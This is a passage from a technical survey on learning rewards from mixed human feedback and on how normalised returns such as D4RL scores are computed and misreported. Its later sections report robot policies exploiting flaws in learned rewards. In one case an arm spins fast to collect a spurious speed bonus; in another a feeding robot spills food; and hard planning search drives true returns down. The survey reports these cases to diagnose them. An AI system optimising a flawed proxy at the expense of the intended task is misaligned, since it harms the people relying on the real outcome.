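where $m$ runs over preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrated actions follow the noisy-rational model. Ratings depend on where the return falls between learned thresholds. The probability that a supervisor stops the robot rises with the value its recent actions have lost.

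An exact calculation would be too slow for most control tasks, so MAVRL approximates it with neural networks. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state-action pair, and another estimates $Q$ values, which the models of demonstrations and stops need. Each training step does the following:

1. Take a batch of each kind of feedback.
2. Draw rewards at random from the predicted means and variances.
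3. Calculate how probable each batch is under its own model.
4. Update both networks to raise these probabilities, with penalties for straying from the prior and for disagreement between the rewards and the $Q$ values.

According to Baur and colleagues, this removes the need to choose how much each source counts. But each model still contains a noise setting such as $\beta$, and in the two-source example those settings determine the answer. Baur and colleagues note that MAVRL could learn these settings too, given plausible priors. Their published objective averages the log-probabilities within each kind of feedback, while Bayes' rule adds them. If the code follows the published formula, one demonstration has as much influence as 64 preferences.

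The table gives normalised returns, on a scale where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
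| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

CartPole was the only task where combining demonstrations and preferences worked better than using either alone. On Lunar Lander, adding preferences to the demonstrations reduced the return by 40 points. Using all four kinds of feedback worked better on the grids, but it also gave the learner more data. When Baur and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single source on the control tasks, but a single source often did better on the grids.

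Baur and colleagues then made the feedback noisier or less well calibrated than the model assumed. On the cliff grid, a learner using all four kinds of feedback kept 90% of its return when the preferences were noisier than expected, but only 38% when the demonstration was noisier. It kept 43% when all four kinds were corrupted, so the demonstration seems to have caused most of the loss. This may be partly because the four kinds had equal weight even though there was only one demonstration.

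### How each design settles a conflict

| Design | Result when the demonstrator shows A and the annotator prefers B |
|---|---|
| DemPref | The assumed reliabilities decide at first; enough further answers can outweigh the demonstration. |
| PAIL | The policy mostly imitates B, if B is among the demonstrations or the learner's own runs. |
| LEOPARD | The reward is a compromise that depends on the β values and the amount of data. |
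| MAVRL | The assumed noise in each source decides, along with how the loss averages the data. |
| AILP | The weight that the designer gives to the preference loss decides. |
| PbAIL | Real preferences can lower the estimated reliability of the virtual preferences that favour the recordings. |

When a demonstration and a preference conflict, none of these designs can determine from the conflict alone whether the demonstrator or the annotator was wrong. PAIL is a sensible choice if the annotator sees clearly and the demonstrator is clumsy, but a misleading camera angle would make it imitate the wrong runs. DemPref with iterated correction is the only design in which people regularly compare new behaviour with their own demonstration.

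Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that a learner should become less certain about the reward when its sources conflict. In their example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. A reward that weights dollars and hours equally would pick the five-hour flight, which is neither the shortest nor the cheapest. Under the full range of trade-offs between the two sources, any of the four flights could be the best, so the assistant should consider them all and ask Alice before booking.

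Their method, MIRD, does this by looking for rewards that would explain behaviour between the two extremes. They tested it only in a toy environment, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. Keeping more rewards under consideration also gives a cautious learner less guidance on how to act. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the learner to stay confident wherever both sources recommend the same behaviour. That makes it useful sooner, but doesn't protect against mistakes that the demonstrator and the annotator share.

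## How is a normalised return computed?

Each robot's true reward has its own scale, so researchers normalise returns before averaging them over tasks or comparing results between papers. A normalised return depends heavily on which two policies define the ends of the normalised scale.

### What the rewards pay for

The usual robots are Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. All four earn reward for moving forward, but the rest of their reward differs. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, HalfCheetah gets no reward for staying upright and its run never ends early. Ant gets 1 point for every step on which its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. It also loses at most a few hundredths of a point per step for large contact forces.

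| Robot | Reward per step | Return for balancing on the spot | Cost of random torques over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $1+v-0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Walker2d | $1+v-0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | about 1,000 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | $v-0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | about 0 | 200 |
| Ant | $1+v-0.5\lVert a\rVert^2-\text{contact cost}$ | about 1,000 | 1,333 |

The last column assumes that each torque is uniformly random between −1 and 1 and that the run lasts the full 1,000 steps. In practice, a Hopper with random torques falls almost immediately.

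Trained experts' returns also differ widely between tasks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of recorded behaviour, lists expert returns of 12,135 on HalfCheetah and 3,234 on Hopper. If a change to a method raises its return by 1,000 on HalfCheetah and lowers it by 900 on Hopper, the average raw return rises. Yet the method has gained only about 8% of the distance between a random policy and the expert on HalfCheetah, and lost about 28% on Hopper. The scale of each task's reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying HalfCheetah's reward by ten would leave its best policy unchanged but make HalfCheetah dominate any raw average.

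### The formula and its reference policies

If $J(\pi)$ is the average true return of policy $\pi$, then

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

Returns are rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1. This rescaling can change which of two methods has the higher average over several robots, but not which scores higher on a single robot, provided the reference policy beats the random one.

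D4RL multiplies the result by 100 and uses undiscounted returns. A score of 0 corresponds to the average return over 100 runs of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. The return that scores 100 depends on the task. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it is the return of an agent trained with SAC on the true reward. For the robot-hand tasks, it is the return of a policy that cloned human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. For some other tasks, it is an estimate of the highest possible return.

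The D4RL paper prints the expert returns but not the random ones. However, it gives the same results in raw and normalised form, so we can solve for the missing number. One method has a raw return of 4,897.0 on HalfCheetah and a normalised score of 41.7. Solving

$$0.417=\frac{4{,}897-R}{12{,}135-R}$$

gives a random return $R$ of about −280. The same calculation for the other two robots completes the table.

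| Robot | Random policy | D4RL expert | D4RL score for balancing on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | about −280 | 12,135.0 | 2 |
| Hopper | about −20 | 3,234.3 | 31 |
| Walker2d | about 0 | 4,592.3 | 22 |

These values agree with results published elsewhere. The documentation of robomimic, a software library for robot learning, lists a HalfCheetah return of 5,664 as 47.9%, the same percentage the formula gives.

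Scores can be above 100 or below 0. In the D4RL paper, one method reached 111.0 on Walker2d by learning from a mixture of expert and half-trained behaviour, and another scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah.

Two collections can use the same formula but have a score of 100 stand for different returns. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) trained stronger experts than D4RL's, with returns 1.34 times as high on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as high on Walker2d. If the random returns are similar, D4RL's expert would score about 75 on Minari's HalfCheetah scale and 67 on its Walker2d scale. Individual papers also choose their own references. In the scores quoted earlier, a 1 for 2IWIL means the return of the optimal policy, while a 100 for MAVRL means the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

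### One result on two scales

LERP, which ranks noisy copies of a cloned policy, shows how much the reference matters. Huo and colleagues report raw returns for a random policy, the clone and LERP. With the clone as the reference, LERP's score on HalfCheetah is

$$\frac{1{,}106.8-(-291.6)}{393.4-(-291.6)}=\frac{1{,}398.4}{685.0}\approx2.04.$$

With D4RL's expert as the reference, the denominator becomes $12{,}135+291.6$ and the score drops to about 0.11.

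| Robot | Random | Clone | LERP | D4RL expert | LERP, clone = 1 | LERP, expert = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −291.6 | 393.4 | 1,106.8 | 12,135 | 2.04 | 0.11 |
| Hopper | 15.9 | 973.2 | 2,808.6 | 3,234 | 2.92 | 0.87 |

LERP did well on both robots compared with the clone. It came close to the expert on Hopper but remained far below it on HalfCheetah. Both scales are legitimate, but someone who reads only "2.04" could easily think that LERP taught HalfCheetah to run well.

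Skipping the subtraction gives yet another number. LERP's raw HalfCheetah return is 2.81 times the clone's because the clone's return is close to zero, which has no special meaning on this scale.

A clone is also an unstable reference, since a worse clone makes every other score larger. On Walker2d, the clone earned only 231 points more than the random policy, so LERP's return of 1,825.7 becomes a score of 7.90. The same return scores 0.40 when D4RL's expert is the reference instead.

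The expert-based scores are approximate because they combine returns from two papers. Huo and colleagues used OpenAI Gym but do not state which version of each environment they ran. Their random policy's return is within about 12 points of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 36 on Hopper, which is some evidence that the versions are similar. But a random policy on Hopper falls too soon to give more than a little evidence about whether the versions would also give similar returns for a fast gait.

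### What has to match before two scores are comparable

The data often affect the score as much as the method does. Fu and colleagues trained the same algorithm, behavioural cloning, on three D4RL datasets for the same robot, Hopper. It scored 29.0 when trained on recordings of one half-trained policy, 11.8 on everything an agent had recorded while reaching that level, and 111.9 on a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour.

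Papers on preferences vary just as widely in their data. LERP started from the behaviour of half-trained policies. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed random, medium and expert D4RL recordings in the ratio 1:2:2 and took 50-step clips from the mixture. Two fifths of that mixture is expert behaviour, so a policy can score highly without outperforming the best behaviour in its data. A dataset's name may not be enough to identify it, because D4RL later released new versions of its locomotion data that fixed a problem with Hopper's performance.

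The numbers of demonstrations and labels have to match too. For example, at the same error rate, RIME did much better on Walker-Walk with 1,000 labels than with 500.

The studies also trained their policies differently. Huo and colleagues trained theirs online, by running the simulated robot with the learned reward. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs offline. They used the learned reward to label every step of a fixed set of recordings, then trained a policy on those recordings with the implicit Q-learning algorithm. Offline training cannot test new actions, so the policy's score depends on what the recordings cover as well as on the reward. Online training can lead to better behaviour, but it can also take the policy into states where the learned reward is wrong.

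Training length is hard to compare between online and offline papers, since online papers usually count simulator steps and offline papers count network updates. It can also affect comparisons within one setting. On Hopper, LERP had learned a competitive policy after about 5 million simulator steps, while D-REX only began to level off at about 8 million, so stopping both at 5 million would have exaggerated LERP's advantage.

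#### Environment versions

The robots have kept their names through versions 0 to 5, but some changes between versions directly affect the return. In version 4, Ant observed 27 numbers by default, and its reward included no contact penalty. In version 5, it observes 105 numbers by default, and the penalty applies unless the user turns it off. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, Walker2d's right foot had less than half the friction of its left foot until version 5 made them equal. Version 5 also stopped giving Hopper its upright bonus on the step when it falls. This changes the return of a given run by only 1 point, but it can also affect what the policy learns.

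The simulator, MuJoCo, has also changed. Younis and colleagues warn that because MuJoCo approximates motion numerically, the same policy can follow different trajectories in different releases. The robomimic developers used a newer version of the simulator's Python interface, and they suspect that this is why a few of their HalfCheetah results differ from published ones.

#### Final or best checkpoint

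A policy's return can rise and fall during training, and some papers report the best checkpoint instead of the last. Suppose a policy's true score stays at 50 and each evaluation has random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent evaluations will average about 65, even though the policy never improved.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how the choice of which evaluation score to report reversed a published ranking. The published results for CURL on Atari games were better than those for DER, an older method, but CURL's score was the maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

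Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint because some offline algorithms become unstable late in training, and the last checkpoint then understates the performance those algorithms reached earlier. They acknowledge that such scores are optimistic and should not be compared with results from final checkpoints. Choosing a checkpoint or tuning a method's settings by true return also uses information that the learner is not supposed to have. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed tuning on some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, and reporting final performance on others, such as Hopper, without further tuning.

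### Averaging over tasks and runs

Papers usually train each method several times per task, with different random seeds, and then summarise all the normalised scores in one number. There are three common summaries:

- The **mean** averages the runs on each task, then averages the tasks.
- The **median** also averages the runs on each task, but then takes the middle task.
- The **interquartile mean** pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest.

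The invented scores below show how these can disagree. Each method has four runs per robot, all with the same score for simplicity.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Humanoid | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

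P beats Q on four robots out of five, but Q has a much higher mean because of Walker2d alone. The median removes that effect but ranks R level with P, although R learned nothing on two robots. The interquartile mean puts P clearly ahead. But it leaves out the highest scores, and a score of 4.0 might be a real breakthrough, so the individual task scores are still worth reading.

A weak reference policy can easily produce an outlier like Q's. With the clone as reference, LERP's scores on the five robots in its paper are 2.04, 2.92, 0.89, 7.90 and 6.18, with a mean of 3.99 and a median of 2.92. Walker2d and Humanoid contribute 71% of the sum, largely because the clone was barely better than random on both. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, where papers had divided scores by those of a baseline algorithm. They recommend using estimates of the lowest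 and highest possible scores instead.

#### How uncertain the summary is

A different set of random seeds would have given a different summary. To estimate by how much, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean, median or interquartile mean of the drawn scores.
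3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their tests on 26 Atari games, this gave good intervals with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three. The interquartile mean had much narrower intervals than the median, which varied so much that it could differ by 20% between two sets of 100 runs of the *same* algorithm. These intervals only cover variation between runs on the chosen tasks, and choosing different robots could change the result by much more.

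Many papers report a standard deviation instead, as Yuan and colleagues do for five seeds. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, not how precisely they estimate the mean. With five runs and roughly normal scores, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean, so it is wider than the printed "±" range.

For LERP on Hopper, the standard deviation over nine trials was 471. If the trials were independent training runs, its expert-based score would be 0.87 ± 0.11, compared with 0.47 ± 0.17 for D-REX. The intervals do not overlap, which supports LERP's lead on this robot. But if all nine trials used the same learned reward, the intervals omit the variation from refitting the reward, and the true uncertainty could be considerably larger.

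Calculating confidence intervals often makes published improvements look less certain. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Most of the algorithms had appeared in papers claiming an improvement over earlier ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly outperformed.

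## What does a high normalised return show about the learned reward?

A normalised return measures how well a policy performs. That depends on the learned reward, but also on the task, the recorded data, the training algorithm and the researchers' choices, so a policy can score well with a poor reward or badly with a good one.

### Tasks that need little reward information

Balancing on the spot scores 31 on D4RL's scale for Hopper and 22 for Walker2d. Any positive constant reward encourages balancing because a fall ends the run, so scores in this range are not evidence that a learner inferred anything about speed. Higher scores require forward movement, but a robot trained only to stay up may also drift or hop forwards. D-REX's constant-reward test on Atari cannot rule this out.

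T-REX's final reward included the simulator's own torque penalty. This hardly matters on Hopper, but the penalty can reach 0.6 points per step on HalfCheetah and 4 on Ant, while the learned part had a standard deviation of about 1 at most. The policies for these two robots therefore optimised a mixture of a learned reward and a correct hand-written one. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, but Brown and colleagues did not report how the learned reward performed without it.

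A policy can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the reward's accuracy. On the Atari game Q\*bert, T-REX's predicted returns tracked the true scores poorly, yet its policy scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. The policy found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

### Offline training on the wrong reward

Offline training can succeed even with a reward that contains no information about the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in 15 D4RL datasets with either zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper, the resulting policies often beat both the recorded behaviour and policies cloned from it. Some beat policies trained on the true reward.

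The explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic and that bad runs in most Hopper datasets are short. Pessimistic algorithms give low values to actions whose consequences the recordings do not cover. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm gives unrecorded states the lowest possible value, $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$. If the reversed reward is −0.6 for every upright step, staying upright forever has a value of −60. Falling leads to states where the recordings stop, so its value is about −100. The algorithm therefore keeps Hopper upright even though the reward penalises every upright step.

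This depends on Li and colleagues' decision to delete the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they used the wrong rewards. With those steps included, the algorithm could have learned from the data that a fall ends the run, and valued falling at about 0, which is better than −60.

They prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions. The reward therefore hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is good.

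Expert recordings have this property because they contain little besides expert behaviour. Hopper's and Walker2d's "medium" recordings have it because longer runs earn more. Their "medium-replay" recordings come from many different policies, so they include good and bad ways to stay upright, and the true reward generally did better there. HalfCheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour. On its medium-expert data, scores fell as the reward moved further from the truth. Results also depended on the algorithm. With wrong rewards on Walker2d, CQL, a popular offline method, failed almost completely, while ATAC, which is provably pessimistic, often did well.

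#### Preference learning against a constant

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a similar check in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* before testing rewards learned from preferences. They used AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those estimated to have better outcomes. If every reward is zero, the weights are equal and AWR reduces to behavioural cloning.

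The table scales their results so that a random policy scores 0 and AWR trained on the true reward scores 100. The "uninformative" column shows the better of the scores from a zero reward and a constant reward. The "learned" column shows the score from their recommended method for choosing which pairs to compare, with labels that always matched the true return.

| Dataset | Uninformative reward | Reward learned from preferences |
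|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97.5 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80.0 | 113.7 |
| Maze2D, small maze | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | −11.5 | 86.4 |

Compared with the constant reward's result in the table, a score of 93.6 on Hopper is weak evidence that the reward was learned successfully. The mazes are much more informative because their recordings, which show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, don't indicate which place is the goal.

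Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which uninformative rewards did clearly worse: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen objects. The last two are weaker choices. On HalfCheetah-random, the true reward produced a return of only 11 on D4RL's scale, about half a point above the zero reward. On Kitchen-complete, the published returns for the true and zero rewards both round to 0.3.

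The two studies got different results on Hopper's medium-replay data. Li and colleagues found that good rewards generally helped, but in the other study AWR's return was 1,127 with a constant reward and 1,046 with the true one. A dataset may be informative with one algorithm but not with another, so researchers need to repeat the check with the algorithm they use.

Another solution is to teach several conflicting tasks from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of CartPole, then used preferences to teach one policy to balance the pole, another to spin it clockwise and a third to spin it anticlockwise. The third policy spun the pole anticlockwise for 190 of 200 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. A bias in the data might favour one of these behaviours but could not produce all three.

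### When the true reward picks the winner

D-REX's published returns come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true return. If returns are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this selection favours methods whose returns vary most between runs. For example, a method that averages 1,500 with a standard deviation of 600 would have an expected best-of-three return of about 2,010, compared with about 1,785 for a method that averages 1,700 with a standard deviation of 100. The second method is still the better choice for anyone who can train only once or cannot see the true return.

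Chen and colleagues also used the true reward earlier in the process, to pick the best of five learned rewards per robot for SSRR. The choice made little difference for SSRR on Hopper, where the five correlations averaged 0.940 with a standard deviation of 0.008. It would have helped D-REX more, because its correlations on Hopper, with its usual cloned rollouts, averaged −0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.129. Since D-REX's rewards were selected the same way, the selection probably does not explain SSRR's lead, but it makes both methods' returns optimistic for a user who has no true reward to select with.

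### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Tien and colleagues found the opposite failure in the experiments described earlier. Their reward models ordered over 90% of unseen pairs correctly, but the resulting policies almost never reached a target or scratched an itch. The researchers then looked for conditions that make this "causal confusion" worse.

Irrelevant inputs were one cause. The true reward for the reaching task depends on the distance to the target and the torques, but the reward model also received the arm's joint speeds. In the training data, high speed happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recorded data, where speeds were moderate. During policy training, the arm could spin much faster than in any recording, and the speed term outweighed everything else. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved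 the policy greatly.

Leaving inputs out of the reward model did as much damage. In the feeding task, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on. When the inputs left out what happened to the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth while spilling its contents. A policy given the same restricted inputs but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so learning the reward required the missing information but performing the task did not.

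Tien and colleagues also added label noise with versions of B-Pref's random, short-sighted, skipping and mistaken annotators. Policy performance fell sharply while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. With the random and skipping annotators, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one test, the random annotator got fewer than 3% of labels wrong, and collecting more labels at the same error rate appeared to make the policy worse. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a method has coped with noisy preferences.

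### Searching harder against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied how hard a robot optimises a learned reward. They used a planner in place of a trained policy:

1. Clone a policy from recorded behaviour, and fit a reward to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model.
2. At each time step, create 256 noisy variants of the clone's next 20 actions and simulate them all.
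3. Give each variant a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$, where $\hat J$ is its predicted return. Average the variants with these weights and execute the first action.

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the planner favour high-scoring variants more strongly, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, only the top-scoring variant counts. The planner used the real simulator, so its failures could not come from bad predictions about movement. Running the same planner with the true reward showed how much of any loss came from the planner.

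The table gives mean true returns. "No search" weights all variants equally, "gentle" is $\lambda=3$ and "hard" is $\lambda=0.01$.

| Task and labels | Clone alone | No search | Gentle | Hard | Hard, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from crowdworkers | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from crowdworkers | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
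| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, gentle search with the learned reward beat the clone, but hard search erased the gain. A researcher who tested only $\lambda=3$ would have reported a success. On the drawer and plate tasks, hard search did far worse than no search. The Hopper result is weaker evidence about the learned reward, because harder search also reduced the return with the true reward, from 575 to 396. Many falls happen too late for a 20-step plan to include them.

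Bakshi and Bose derive when the return should turn downwards. With $\eta=1/\lambda$, the average true return $J$ of a plan drawn with these weights changes according to

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[J]=\operatorname{Cov}(J,\hat J),$$

where the covariance uses the current weights. Harder search helps only as long as the reward model ranks the planner's current favourites roughly correctly.

Suppose the planner can choose among Hopper runs A, B and C, with true returns of 3, 2 and 0 (in thousands). The reward model predicts 3, 4 and 0, so its only mistake is overrating B. Equal weights give an average true return of 1.67. At $\lambda=1$ the average rises to 2.24, mainly because the planner avoids C. At $\lambda=0.5$ it falls to 2.12, and the hardest search always picks B, for a return of 2. Overrating B starts to lower the average only once the planner already avoids C.

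#### How many labels were enough?

Adding simulated labels eventually fixed the problem on the drawer task. With 2,000 labels, hard search scored 948 and gentle search scored 899. Bakshi and Bose estimate that a small amount of search changed from harmful to helpful at about 1,200 labels. That threshold does not apply to other tasks. Even with 2,000 labels, return on the plate task still fell from 977 to 319, while on a window-opening task search helped at every label budget.

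The choice of behaviour to label mattered as well as the number of labels. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504.

The human labels on the drawer task were the most accurate but gave the worst result. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs without knowing the true order, and agreed with it on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. Hard search on the resulting reward never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The cause seems to be the omission of the 55 pairs marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose relabelled all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result, but when they dropped only the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened, even though every remaining label was correct. Many methods drop close pairs because they are the hardest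 to label, but the planner often has to choose between plans that are just as close.

### Other ways to judge a reward

#### Held-out preference accuracy

This measure takes the least work and doesn't require the true reward, but it covers only familiar behaviour. Bakshi and Bose's reward for the drawer, fitted to 500 simulated labels, ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its predictions for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

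#### Correlation with true return

Researchers can calculate a learned reward's correlation with the true reward on any trajectories, including ones better than the demonstrations, but the result depends heavily on which they choose. If half the runs are falls and half are fast hops, a reward that separates the two groups gets a high correlation even if it can't rank the runs within each group. SSRR's reward on Hopper had a correlation of 0.940 but put only 85.4% of pairs in the right order.

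A low correlation can also be misleading. Bakshi and Bose's learned reward for Hopper had a per-step correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but 0.66 among the planner's candidate plans.

#### Reward distance

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) measures the difference between two reward functions directly, without training a policy. It first removes shaping terms, which cannot change the optimal policy, then calculates

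$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of states and actions. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. Rescaling a reward by a positive number makes no difference.

The choice of states and actions can reverse the verdict. Tien and colleagues measured how far two learned rewards for the feeding task were from the true one:

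| Labels | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on behaviour during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looks better on the training data but worse on the behaviour the policy reached. A larger neural network showed the same pattern in another test. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was lower than a smaller network's on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but higher on the behaviour reached during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). EPIC did detect the missing food inputs, with distances of about 0.7 on both sets. To use EPIC well, a researcher needs the true reward and has to know in advance what behaviour the policy will reach during optimisation.

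#### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods update the reward and the policy together, so the final reward only needs to guide a policy that is already good and may be useless for training a poor one. GAIL is the extreme case, because its fully trained discriminator gives a uniform reward. Freezing the reward and training a new policy on it tests whether the reward is enough to learn the task from. T-REX, D-REX and SSRR all finish learning the reward before they train the final policy, so their results already include this test.

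A new policy can still fail because of the optimiser. To find out, researchers can evaluate both the new policy and a reference policy trained on the true reward under the *learned* reward. Tien and colleagues did this on HalfCheetah:

| Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return, new / reference | Learned return, new / reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,627 / 3,447 | 1,608 / 1,101 |
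| 7,140 | 99.3% | 2,968 / 3,447 | 684 / 676 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 1,237 / 3,447 | 191 / 816 |

With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, so the error was in the reward. With 52,326, it correctly scored the reference policy higher, but training failed to find a policy as good. The largest dataset produced the worst policy even though its reward ranked the two policies correctly. Tien and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah's reward is easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs. Good results on this robot may therefore not carry over to tasks with more complicated rewards.

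### Controls for a convincing comparison

- **Uninformative rewards.** Train the same algorithm on zero, constant, random and reversed rewards. Li and colleagues summarise the results for zero, random and reversed rewards as $J^*/(J^*-J_{\text{worst}})$, where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest of the three. If the best return is 100, a worst result of 60 gives 2.5 and one of 95 gives 20. The higher the number, the less the dataset can reveal about a learned reward. If the method adds a hand-written term such as a torque penalty, test that term with a constant reward too.
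- **The true reward.** Train on it with the same algorithm, data and budget. If this also fails, as hard search did on Hopper, a low score is not evidence against the learned reward.
- **Selection without the true return.** Fix the rule for choosing seeds, checkpoints and reward models in advance, using only information the learner would have, and report every run.
- **Several levels of optimisation.** Freeze the reward, train new policies on it, and plot true return against training time or search strength. A single point can fall just before the return starts to drop.
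- **New comparisons on the final behaviour.** Ask someone to rank pairs that the optimised policy or planner produced, including close ones, and check them against the reward. This person should not be the original annotator. Bakshi and Bose used 100 such comparisons to decide how far their planner should trust the drawer reward. When the comparisons came from the person who had labelled the training data, the planner trusted the reward too much and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's comparisons, it hardly searched and opened the drawer every time.
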